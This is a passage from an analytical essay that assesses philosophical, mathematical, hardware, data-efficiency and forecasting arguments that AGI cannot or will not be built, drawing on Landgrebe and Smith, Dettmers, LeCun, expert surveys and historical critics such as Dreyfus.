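The gamble is non-ergodic but easy to model. The previous paragraphs contain a complete model of it, and a short program can simulate it or work out that most players will lose. Tracking the logarithm of wealth even removes the difficulty. Each round adds 0.405 to it or subtracts 0.511 from it, so the average change is about −0.053 whether one follows a single player for a long time or many players for one round. Non-ergodicity alone therefore can't put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith accept that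 the gamble is a simple case and that it does not generalise to real complex systems. Their argument then depends mainly on the other features of those systems, especially the claim that the rules themselves keep changing.

### From the gamble to machine learning

A developer trains a model by adjusting it until it makes few errors on a set of examples. The average error on those examples is the *empirical risk*:

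R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

- f is the model.
- x_i is an example, such as a question, and y_i is the right answer to it.
- ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the model's answer and the right one.
- n is the number of examples.

The *true risk* measures how well the model performs in use, as the average penalty over all the cases it will encounter. The empirical risk is a good estimate of it if the training examples and the later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human behaviour, because the process that generates the data is non-ergodic and later cases will always include some that the training data does not cover. A low training error then "provides no guarantee as to future performance".

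Suppose a model gets 1% of familiar cases wrong and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the training cases are unfamiliar, its training error is about 2.5%. If 40% of the cases in use are unfamiliar, its error rises to 12.6%, although the model hasn't changed. Failures like this are common, and they can't be predicted from the training error.

But the size of the problem depends on how well the model's training carries over to unfamiliar cases. If the same model got only 2% of those cases wrong, its overall error would rise from about 1.05% to 1.4%, which hardly matters. Landgrebe and Smith show that training error alone can't guarantee such a good result, but they don't show that the result is impossible. A doctor who moves to another country has no proof that her training will work there, but she may still treat her patients well because most of what she learned about bodies is true in both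 places.

A claim in the book's first edition lets us test this step. Landgrebe and Smith wrote there that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport quotes the passage and adds in a note that ChatGPT arguably does generate such responses, though in his view without understanding them. Landgrebe and Smith were right about the data. Even if each turn of a conversation could go only ten ways, there would be 10^20 possible conversations of twenty turns, and no company could collect more than a tiny share of them. But it didn't follow that a network couldn't be trained to respond appropriately, because a model doesn't need to have seen a conversation to respond sensibly to it.

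### Learning from a single history

Non-ergodic processes can also be learnable in a stricter, mathematical sense. In *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013) study processes that are mixtures of simpler ones. In their simplest example, a single fair coin flip determines whether a sequence is all zeros or all ones. The average over all possible sequences is one half, but any single sequence averages 0 or 1, so the process is non-ergodic.

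Someone who sees "0, 0, 0" can never learn from this sequence that ones were equally likely at the start, but they can still predict every later digit. Shalizi and Kontorovich argue that a learner should care about the future of the history it is in, not about an average over histories it will never meet. They prove that, with that target, if a given number of examples is enough to learn each of the simpler processes, it is also enough to learn the mixture. They also mention a paper in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued on similar grounds that weather forecasters neither need nor benefit from a full model of the atmosphere.

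Their theorem applies only when each of the simpler processes is learnable. The guarantees they use hold if a process's statistics stay the same over time and its distant past has less and less influence on its future. Human history may not meet these conditions, since people invent new technologies and change their laws. So the theorem shows that a non-ergodic process can be learnable, but it doesn't refute the claim that a world with changing rules is hard to learn about.

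### How a brain copes with novelty

People live in the same changing world and have also learned only from the past. If a mismatch between past and future were enough to rule out good performance, it would rule it out for people too. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a relevant difference between brains and machines. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence.

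This describes the ability but doesn't explain it. People are probably also prepared to some extent. An adult who deals calmly with a stranger's unexpected question has had decades of practice with other strangers, and has a brain that evolution shaped over millions of years. Much about the situation is therefore familiar, even though the question is new. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no machine could have whatever lets a brain use old experience in new cases.

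Relatedly, Simon doubts that people cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes in any very strong sense, and notes that computer models, with all their faults, are the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. If rough models are good enough for coping, a machine can use them too. If they aren't, people don't cope either. Either way, an AI doesn't need a better model of the world than those available to people.

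Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they do not argue this way, and that it is a mistake to think of the human mind as a kind of computer. But if they are right, and people cope without computing a model of their surroundings, then coping does not require an accurate model of a complex world, and the difficulty of building one is no reason to think that a machine can't cope. Only the argument about copying the brain itself would remain.

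In their 2026 essay they also appeal to practical intelligence, a skill that works below the level of consciousness and supports the rest of thinking. They hold that machines can't acquire it because nobody could provide the training data. Written records may indeed be inadequate, since people can't fully describe how they balance on a bicycle. The argument is less convincing for a robot that learns to balance by falling over many times, because the robot produces its own data.

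### The argument from physics

People who think AGI is possible often argue that a computer could, if necessary, simulate a brain. The original Church–Turing thesis, from the 1930s, concerns calculation: anything that a person can work out by following a mechanical procedure, a Turing machine can work out too. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger version about physical objects, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. The argument uses it like this:

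1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes over time according to physical laws.
3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as required. This is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.
4. So a computer could simulate a brain.
5. Intellectual work consists of taking in information and producing information, so a simulated brain with suitable inputs and outputs could do the work that the real brain does.

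Landgrebe and Smith's version of the argument stops at step 4. Step 5 matters because simulating something does not always produce the thing itself. A simulated storm does not make anyone wet, but a simulated chess player makes real chess moves. Rapaport similarly argues that an emulation can be the real thing when what it reproduces is information, as with thinking.

The computer in step 3 may have to be a quantum computer. To describe a general quantum state of 300 particles, each with two possible conditions, an ordinary computer would have to store 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Deutsch showed that ordinary Turing machines don't satisfy his principle in the strict sense he intended, and proposed a universal quantum computer that would.

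### Landgrebe and Smith's three rejoinders

Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that physics has only very incomplete models of nature outside artificial or highly idealised settings. But the argument needs only the brain processes that matter for thinking to be computable, not every object in the universe, and Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, don't dispute that these processes are. So their disagreement with Deutsch about physics in general does little to weaken the argument about brains.

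Their most important rejoinder is that nobody could obtain the information the simulation requires. In quantum mechanics, applying the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) to the starting state of a closed system gives its state at a later time t. Here ħ is a constant of nature, and H, the *Hamiltonian*, encodes the energies and forces in the system. For a human brain, someone would have to specify H and the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, along with everything in the surroundings that affects them. Even at one byte per particle, which is far too little, a list of the particles alone would take up 100 trillion terabytes.

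This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever copy a particular person's brain particle by particle, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone will build something with a brain's abilities. Simon illustrates the difference with hurricanes. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, to build AGI, engineers need a new system of the same general kind as a brain, with human-level intelligence, rather than a replica of a particular person's brain.

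Landgrebe and Smith argue that the details matter because intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, and even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs it. Drunkenness does show that thinking depends on brain chemistry. But people can still do arithmetic despite constant small disturbances to their brains, which lose cells, change temperature slightly and replace their molecules. A model might therefore represent the effect of alcohol on the signals between cells without tracking each molecule. Scientists don't yet know how much detail thinking depends on, and they can't work it out from the number of particles in a brain.

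Landgrebe and Smith's remaining reply is that an exact simulation would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict an open environment. That is true, but a living brain also has only one history, and it can't predict an open environment either. If a simulated brain received the same sights and sounds as a real one, it would respond as the real one does, with the same skill and mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith can't hold both that a real brain copes with novelty and that an exact copy would not, unless they identify some further difference between the two.

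### Networks that can approximate any function

Some people offer a mathematical argument for AGI that has nothing to do with brains. If intelligent behaviour is a function, meaning a rule that assigns an output to each input, then a large enough neural network should be able to represent it. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved *universal approximation* theorems in 1989 that seem to support this. In the version that Landgrebe and Smith give, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε greater than zero, there is a network

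g(x) = C · σ(A · x + b)

that differs from f by less than ε everywhere in the region. A, b and C contain the numbers that training adjusts. The symbol σ stands for a fixed operation that each unit in the network's single hidden layer carries out, and it can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial.

A common choice is σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Ten such units can approximate x² between 0 and 1:

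g(x) = 0.1 σ(x) + 0.2 σ(x − 0.1) + 0.2 σ(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2 σ(x − 0.9)

The result is a chain of ten straight lines that stays within 0.0025 of the curve. With a hundred units, the largest error falls to 0.000025.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the theorem removes one possible obstacle, since it shows that neural networks have enough capacity to represent the right function. They name three limits, some more relevant to the argument than others.

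- *Existence.* The theorem guarantees that suitable numbers exist, not that training on a finite amount of data will find them. This is right, and it is enough to stop anyone from proving AGI feasible in this way.
- *A bounded region.* The theorem promises nothing outside the region. Beyond 1, the ten-unit network continues in a straight line, so at x = 3 it gives 4.8 when the right answer is 9. Landgrebe and Smith object that the situations in nature form an open and shifting range. But any message below a fixed length belongs to a bounded set, however surprising its content. A more serious worry for a chatbot is that its training data covers only part of that set.
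- *A stable target.* The theorem assumes that there is one fixed function to approximate. People give different answers to the same question on different days, so a function from questions to answers may not exist. Engineers can get round some of this by including the earlier conversation in the input, or by having the network produce a probability for each possible answer. AGI also doesn't require one particular person's pattern of responses, because many different patterns would be good enough.

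### Does the model have to be perfect?

Landgrebe and Smith claim that an adequate method of modelling complex systems is impossible, not just unknown, and they give the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility. But Turing proved his result, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. Landgrebe and Smith support the claim with the failure of past methods and the opinions of eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, that the revolution in mathematics that such a method would need is impossible. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have said the same about calculus.

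Landgrebe and Smith also liken AGI to a perpetual motion machine. As Rapaport points out, designs for perpetual motion conflict with well-established laws of physics, but no known law forbids a machine from matching people at intellectual tasks. So although people can rightly reject those designs without examining each one, the comparison doesn't justify rejecting AGI in the same way.

Rapaport's other main objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith ask self-driving cars for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide, which no human driver offers. Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. He also thinks that incomplete models may be necessary, not merely good enough. A person who had to attend to every detail of a scene couldn't act in time, and a balloonist who knew the position of every gas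 molecule would find most of that knowledge a distraction.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument depends on perfection. They say that mathematics can capture only regularities, and that people have no idea how to emulate human intelligence at any level of exactness. This is hard to reconcile with what they write elsewhere. Their 2026 essay describes LLMs as partial models that get syntax mostly right, and *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares machine modelling of the mind to weather forecasting. Forecasts are useful because the atmosphere, though chaotic, has regularities. Farmers can plan a harvest around tomorrow's forecast, though not around one for a day next year.

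Once both sides accept partial models, they disagree about how much of people's intellectual work depends on regularities that a machine could learn, and how accurate the machine has to be. Grammar, bookkeeping and medical diagnosis contain a great many regularities, while comforting a particular friend may contain fewer. The mathematics of ergodicity doesn't determine the limit of what machines can learn, so people have to find it by building systems and testing them.

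### Does AI have to model a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith's book also relies on the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport distinguishes emulation from simulation. One program *simulates* another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by any method, and *emulates* it if it also works in the same way. He thinks that most AI researchers aim only at simulation, and that a machine need only fall within the range of human ability, since people differ a great deal.

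He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to a claim that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Ladders may be too short, but people went by rocket. Landgrebe and Smith say that later in the book they reject alternatives to emulation. But a review of known methods can't justify "never", because it can't exclude methods that nobody has thought of.

Landgrebe and Smith also assume that engineers must be able to model a machine's behaviour before they can build it. Rapaport mentions steam engines, which people built and improved although they could not analyse them fully. Similarly, LLM developers write the training procedure but not the billions of numbers it produces, and they can't work out from those numbers how the model will answer. Landgrebe and Smith count such networks as "implicit" models and expect them to fail as well. That conclusion requires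 not only the premise that people can't write down equations for the mind, but also the premise that training can't find an adequate substitute.

Simon questions whether computers are as different from complex systems as the book suggests. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to simple rules, complicated patterns arise that arguably show the seven features if one looks at the events inside the simulation. A neural network's weights keep changing during training, and the process can get stuck in one region and never visit others, which is non-ergodic behaviour. This doesn't make a network intelligent, but if complexity is what makes brains adaptable, machines may be able to have it too.

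### The prediction about unfamiliar material

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that an LLM processes, if those sequences were absent from their training. The prediction applies only when the test data are non-ergodic, continually renewed and resistant to optimisation.

Taken literally, the prediction has already failed. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10^30 sensible passages of thirty tokens, far more than any training set could hold. Most long messages people type into chatbots are therefore new sequences, and chatbots often answer them well. The prediction is interesting only if it concerns new kinds of material, but Landgrebe and Smith don't say how different from the training data a case has to be to count as new.

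Questions about the future would meet most of their conditions. Every month, testers could ask a model to predict events such as the result of a strike or the price of wheat. No training data could contain the answers, the supply of questions would never run out, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves count politics and markets as complex systems. People would answer the same questions with the same background information, and testers would compare both sets of answers with a crude rule, such as "nothing will change". If Landgrebe and Smith are right, people should beat the rule, machines should not, and newer machines should do no better than older ones. A model that beat both the rule and most of the people for several years would be strong evidence against them.

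Landgrebe and Smith offer thin evidence for the prediction. They cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing complexity. One was the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution is in many textbooks and websites, so a model that fails on a large version may fail because the task is long rather than because the material is new. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that models achieve "measurable, if more modest" results on tests designed to resist contamination, including about 23% at the launch of one that drew on unpublished software. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result counts somewhat against their prediction too.

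None of these tests meets all of Landgrebe and Smith's conditions, so their broader prediction remains open. The prediction also needs a stated limit before anyone can test it fairly. Without one, Landgrebe and Smith could dismiss any success by saying that the material was not new enough or that developers had optimised for the test, and their opponents could dismiss any failure by saying that the next model will do better.

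## Checking the argument that AGI is out of reach in practice

Even if no theorem rules out AGI, building it might cost too much, take too much data or require methods nobody has. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that computing hardware is close to its physical limits. Other critics argue that machines need far too much experience to learn what people learn quickly, and LeCun argues that LLMs are the wrong kind of system. People use all three arguments to deny that AGI is coming, but "never", "not by this method" and "not soon" are different conclusions that need different evidence.

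### The physical limits of computing

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the fact that a computer has to move data as well as calculate with it. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient, but they help less with moving data, which takes longer over longer distances. Designers already give most of a chip's area to memory. They could easily add more calculating units, but these would sit idle waiting for data.

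The rest of his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each equal step of improvement in AI takes exponentially more resources.
2. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, used to improve fast enough to cancel out this growth in cost.
3. The performance that a dollar buys peaked around 2018. Later gains came from one-off changes, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4, and designers have nearly run out of these. Better ways of connecting chips will stop helping in 2026 or 2027.
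4. Researchers can't gain much from a new network design, because the transformer, the design behind LLMs, is already close to the physical optimum.
5. Developers therefore have one or two more years of scaling left.

The first step amounts to a simple formula:

P = a + b × log₁₀(C)

- P is the system's performance on some scale.
- C is the amount of computation that went into it.
- a is a constant that sets the starting point.
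- b is the gain from each tenfold increase in computation.

If each tenfold increase in computation adds b points, a system G points short of human level needs 10^(G/b) times as much computation to close the gap. When b is 10, a gap of 10 points takes 10 times as much computation, which a rich company might afford, while a gap of 60 points takes a million times as much, which nobody could. Dettmers doesn't estimate the gap. His argument gives a good reason to expect progress to become more expensive, but it doesn't show that money or chips will run out before machines reach human level.

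Spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the increase over 2025 at 77%. Three more years of such growth would bring the four companies' yearly capital spending to about $4 trillion, more than a tenth of the American economy's current annual output. Unless AI earns enormous sums by then, growth in computing power will have to slow.

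Progress in the models themselves had not slowed by September 2026, nine months after Dettmers wrote. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark scores into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. Epoch's estimate for the period since September 2024 is 14 points a year. This is only a weak test of his argument, because his deadline is the end of 2027 and he predicts steady gains at rapidly rising cost in the first step of the argument.

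Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers within a week. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he thinks that developers greatly underuse their chips, and that designing software and hardware together would bring the next tenfold gain. His employer sells computing power for AI, so it benefits if customers believe him. In the formula, a tenfold gain adds one more step of b points, which would postpone the limit Dettmers describes but not remove it.

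Some of the best evidence that software can substitute for hardware comes from Dettmers himself. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes his work on a small open model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The model often misspelled function names and left out closing tags from its commands. After he changed the harness to correct these errors, it solved 24% of the problems, while OpenAI's widely used GPT-4o solved 25% in comparable harnesses of the time. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance can therefore fall steeply even while the cost of the best models rises. Dettmers accepts that such innovations may matter more than scale, and warns that they could make the big laboratories' hardware a liability. But if software can substitute for hardware, limits on hardware alone can't show that AGI will never be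 built.

His comparison with the brain doesn't support his argument either. He says human brains can't grow any larger because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to sustain both her own brain and her baby's if they were bigger. Engineers don't have this limit, since a data centre can draw millions of times the brain's roughly 20 watts. The brain also shows that matter can produce human-level intelligence on very little energy, although it doesn't show that silicon chips can.

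Dettmers also defines AGI to include physical work, and expects robots to have a limited impact because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. He adds that many of the tasks robots still can't do, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, aren't worth automating. That may explain why nobody will build some robots, but it has no bearing on AGI defined only by intellectual tasks. For intellectual tasks, his argument supports the claim that scaling alone won't keep producing progress for much longer and, if the gap to AGI is large, that AGI won't arrive soon.

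### How much experience a learner needs

In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league in the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated many human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of about 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so the program needed over 2,500 times as much.

Critics who rely on such comparisons argue that general intelligence *is* the ability to learn quickly, and that more data can't make up for slow learning. For many skills the data doesn't exist. Psychotherapists rarely publish recordings of their sessions, and diplomats negotiate behind closed doors. In other cases the task changes before a slow learner can catch up, as when StarCraft players invent a new strategy. LeCun applies the argument to driving. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a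 Chinese news report of a talk in Seoul, he said that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere.

But the teenager has been watching things move for sixteen years. LeCun has estimated how much data that involves, as reported by 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second:

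16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. LeCun rounds this to about 100 terabytes, the same as his rounded figure for the raw data a four-year-old has taken in. It would therefore be fairer to compare the teenager's driving lessons with the extra practice that an already trained model needs for a new task.

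That extra practice is sometimes small. Dettmers's team trained a small model on just 500 examples of searching through code, and it became almost as good at searching as the best models of the time. Learning to *edit* code took many more examples. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra also mastered most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the human baseline. Machines' learning efficiency evidently varies widely from task to task, which a single figure such as 2,500 doesn't show.

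Slow learning also matters less when developers can copy the result. A million teenagers who each practise driving for 50 hours spend 50 million hours in total, whereas developers can train one system and install it in a million cars. Copying doesn't help when a task keeps changing or there is nothing to learn from, so the argument from learning efficiency remains strong in those cases.

To show that AGI will never be built, the argument's supporters would have to show that no machine could learn as efficiently as a person. Whatever evolution built in to make children quick learners passes from parents to children largely through the genome, which has about three billion letters and would fit in less than a gigabyte. The built-in assumptions that learning requires therefore can't be too long to write down. Finding them may still be very hard, as van Rooij and her colleagues would point out,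 and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to do it. The argument therefore supports the claim that giving today's learners more data won't be enough, at least for skills that leave few records, and it gives some support to the claim that AGI won't arrive soon.

Some critics do commit to a date. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* also predicts that AGI will not be imminent then. It cites the poor scores of frontier models on the first two ARC benchmarks, which it calls a deliberately low bar for AI. Astra's results on the third have since weakened that evidence, but the forecast is easy to check.

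### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a company that aims to build a different kind of AI. He had already said in a May 2025 interview, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI. Brown University (2026) reports that in an April lecture he treated the approach as essentially a dead end. He gives three main reasons:

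- *Prediction.* Predicting the next token works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most information from the physical world is much less so.
- *Memory.* LLMs have no lasting memory of their interactions and don't learn from new experiences, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.
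- *Data.* Text records only a narrow part of what people know, and even the largest collections hold no more data than a small child has seen.

LeCun proposes *world models*, systems that learn to predict the results of an action and use those predictions to plan. A robot that knocks a cup off a table needs to predict that the cup will fall and probably break, but not where each splinter will land. He wants a model that can ignore such details.

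LeCun's argument about data is weaker than his figures suggest, because the number of bytes a learner receives is a poor measure of how much it can learn. Most of what the eye sends at one moment repeats what it sent a moment earlier, while a textbook page contains little repetition. People who are blind from birth develop normal intelligence without any data from the optic nerve, although they do have touch and hearing. LeCun's conclusion that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI doesn't apply to current frontier models, because their developers also train them on images and on practice at tasks.

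Lack of memory is a weakness of LLMs, but developers can try to fix it without abandoning them. For instance, software around the model can save notes between sessions, and future models might keep learning after release. If a system with enough of these additions could do everything people do, LeCun might say that it was no longer an LLM, and its makers might disagree. Anyone who wants to test his claim has to decide beforehand which additions are allowed.

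Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, his argument rules out only that one method. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that in June he hoped his own approach might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". He also allowed that building better language models could be one path, though a slow one. His startup, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion on the strength of this view, so he has a financial interest in the rival approach failing. But one of the best-known critics of LLMs still expects machines to reach human-level intelligence and is trying to build them.

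### What experts expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question was only about scaling current approaches, so a respondent who expected AGI by 2035 through some new technique would also have answered "very unlikely". The figure therefore doesn't show that experts don't expect AGI, although sceptics often cite it as evidence of this.

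The figure may not represent all 475 participants, either. They chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI, which concerns systems that act in the physical world (AAAI, 2025). The report's chapter on embodied AI concludes that there seem so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to agents that match or exceed human performance. The survey also predates the models of 2026.

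A more recent survey asked about AGI by any method. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, and *superforecasters* with a record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for this purpose as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

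- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will be built by 2100. Assuming that it is, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. News reports that quote only the year 2050 leave out this condition. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. The 20% chance that AGI isn't built by 2100 includes the chance that it is built later, so few of these experts can be confident that it will never be built.

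The question is about what other panelists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI will exist. A system could meet the definition even if most of the panel disputed that it did. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post about the same panel, notes that researchers often ask such indirect questions to get more honest answers.

Forecasters have underestimated some specific results badly. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) noted on X. The 2026 panel also forecast METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled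 person. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Forecasts of AGI have moved earlier too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The 2026 superforecasters' answers imply about 40% by 2047, but the two surveys used different definitions.

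People who underestimated benchmark scores could still be right about when AGI will arrive. An Olympiad problem is short and has an answer that judges can check, while the 2026 definition covers nearly all useful non-physical work in every occupation that involves it, including jobs whose results take months to judge. A forecaster might reasonably expect machines to master competition mathematics well before they master that range of work.

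## How past claims that AI cannot do a task have fared

Some claims about what machines will never do are old enough to check. In 1950, when few computers existed, Turing collected claims that no machine would ever be kind or funny, know right from wrong, make a mistake, learn from experience, use words properly, enjoy strawberries and cream, fall in love or do something really new.

People usually gave no reasons for such claims, and Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they knew. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly, built for a narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He thought many of the limitations came from a lack of storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines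 rarely had room for even a thousand digits, and the Manchester computer he worked with held about 20 kilobytes.

Machines have since done some of the things on Turing's 1950 list of what people said they could never do. AlphaStar learned StarCraft from experience, and chatbots use words properly by most ordinary standards. Chatbots also make mistakes, in a way Turing foresaw. He distinguished a fault in the machinery from a false conclusion reached by a machine working as designed, for instance when it generalises from examples. A chatbot can give the wrong date for a battle even though every circuit worked. Other items, such as enjoying strawberries, concern subjective experience rather than performance, so no test score could show whether a machine can do them.

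### Lovelace's objection

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that this did not rule out an original machine, and said that she had seen no evidence for one. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that was original, though this doesn't show that such a machine exists.

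A stronger form of the objection is that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what to expect. He had also written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones. People who make this objection assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it.

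A program can surprise us without being original, as dice do. But Lovelace's description of a machine that does what we know how to order it to do doesn't fit programs that learn. A chess program that learns by playing against itself finds moves its programmers didn't know how to tell it to play. Critics can still deny the program credit for those moves, but it doesn't follow that it will play only moves its programmers thought of.

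### Dreyfus on chess and know-how

Unlike the people Turing had in mind, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave detailed reasons. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) starts from a chess player thinking aloud, who noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. Good players consider fewer than a hundred positions per move, too few to have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus concluded that they "zero in" on promising areas through a vague awareness of the whole board, which he called *fringe consciousness*. He argued that a computer can only count out moves one after another, and that chess has too many for this to work. A chess position allows about 30 legal moves and a checkers position about 7, so looking six moves ahead means considering 729 million sequences in chess but only about 118,000 in checkers.

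He also thought that only people could tell the essential from the accidental or tolerate ambiguity. He argued that digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, but would make little headway with chess and none with informal activities such as using natural language, solving riddles or recognising distorted patterns. He wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", and that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

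Within two years Dreyfus had lost a game to a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The AI researcher Seymour Papert had arranged the game, and a computing newsletter printed it with Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was not a significant advance because it was no world champion, Dreyfus was claiming only that machines could not have superhuman ability. If the program was a significant advance, his method of finding the limits of machines had failed in a case that people could check.

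Dreyfus's remark may well have been accurate when he made it, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it. Papert objected that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm as proof that a problem had no solution, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Dreyfus had also argued that a machine betting on horses must sometimes do worse than an intelligent person because it must ignore some facts that might matter, such as a jockey's quarrel with the owner, but Papert pointed out that people ignore such facts too.

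Machines succeeded at chess by the method Dreyfus had thought inadequate, though he may still have been right about how people notice an undefended rook. Greenblatt's program searched sequences of plausible moves selected by crude rules, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions.

Dreyfus's 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* stressed practical know-how, which the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* describes as knowledge that people hold intuitively and not as symbols. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books took him to mean that computers could not conceivably imitate abilities such as tolerating ambiguity. Digital computers now translate between languages and recognise faces in poor photographs, so that claim was wrong. But they don't do it by following rules written by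 programmers, which was the approach he was attacking. In 1965 Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with patterns and "vague similarities" and whose parts would not have simple, easily described functions. That description fits neural networks fairly well, although they run on the digital machines Dreyfus had ruled out.

### Hofstadter on chess

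The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter believed that machines could in principle think, but in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat every human player. He thought any program that good would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

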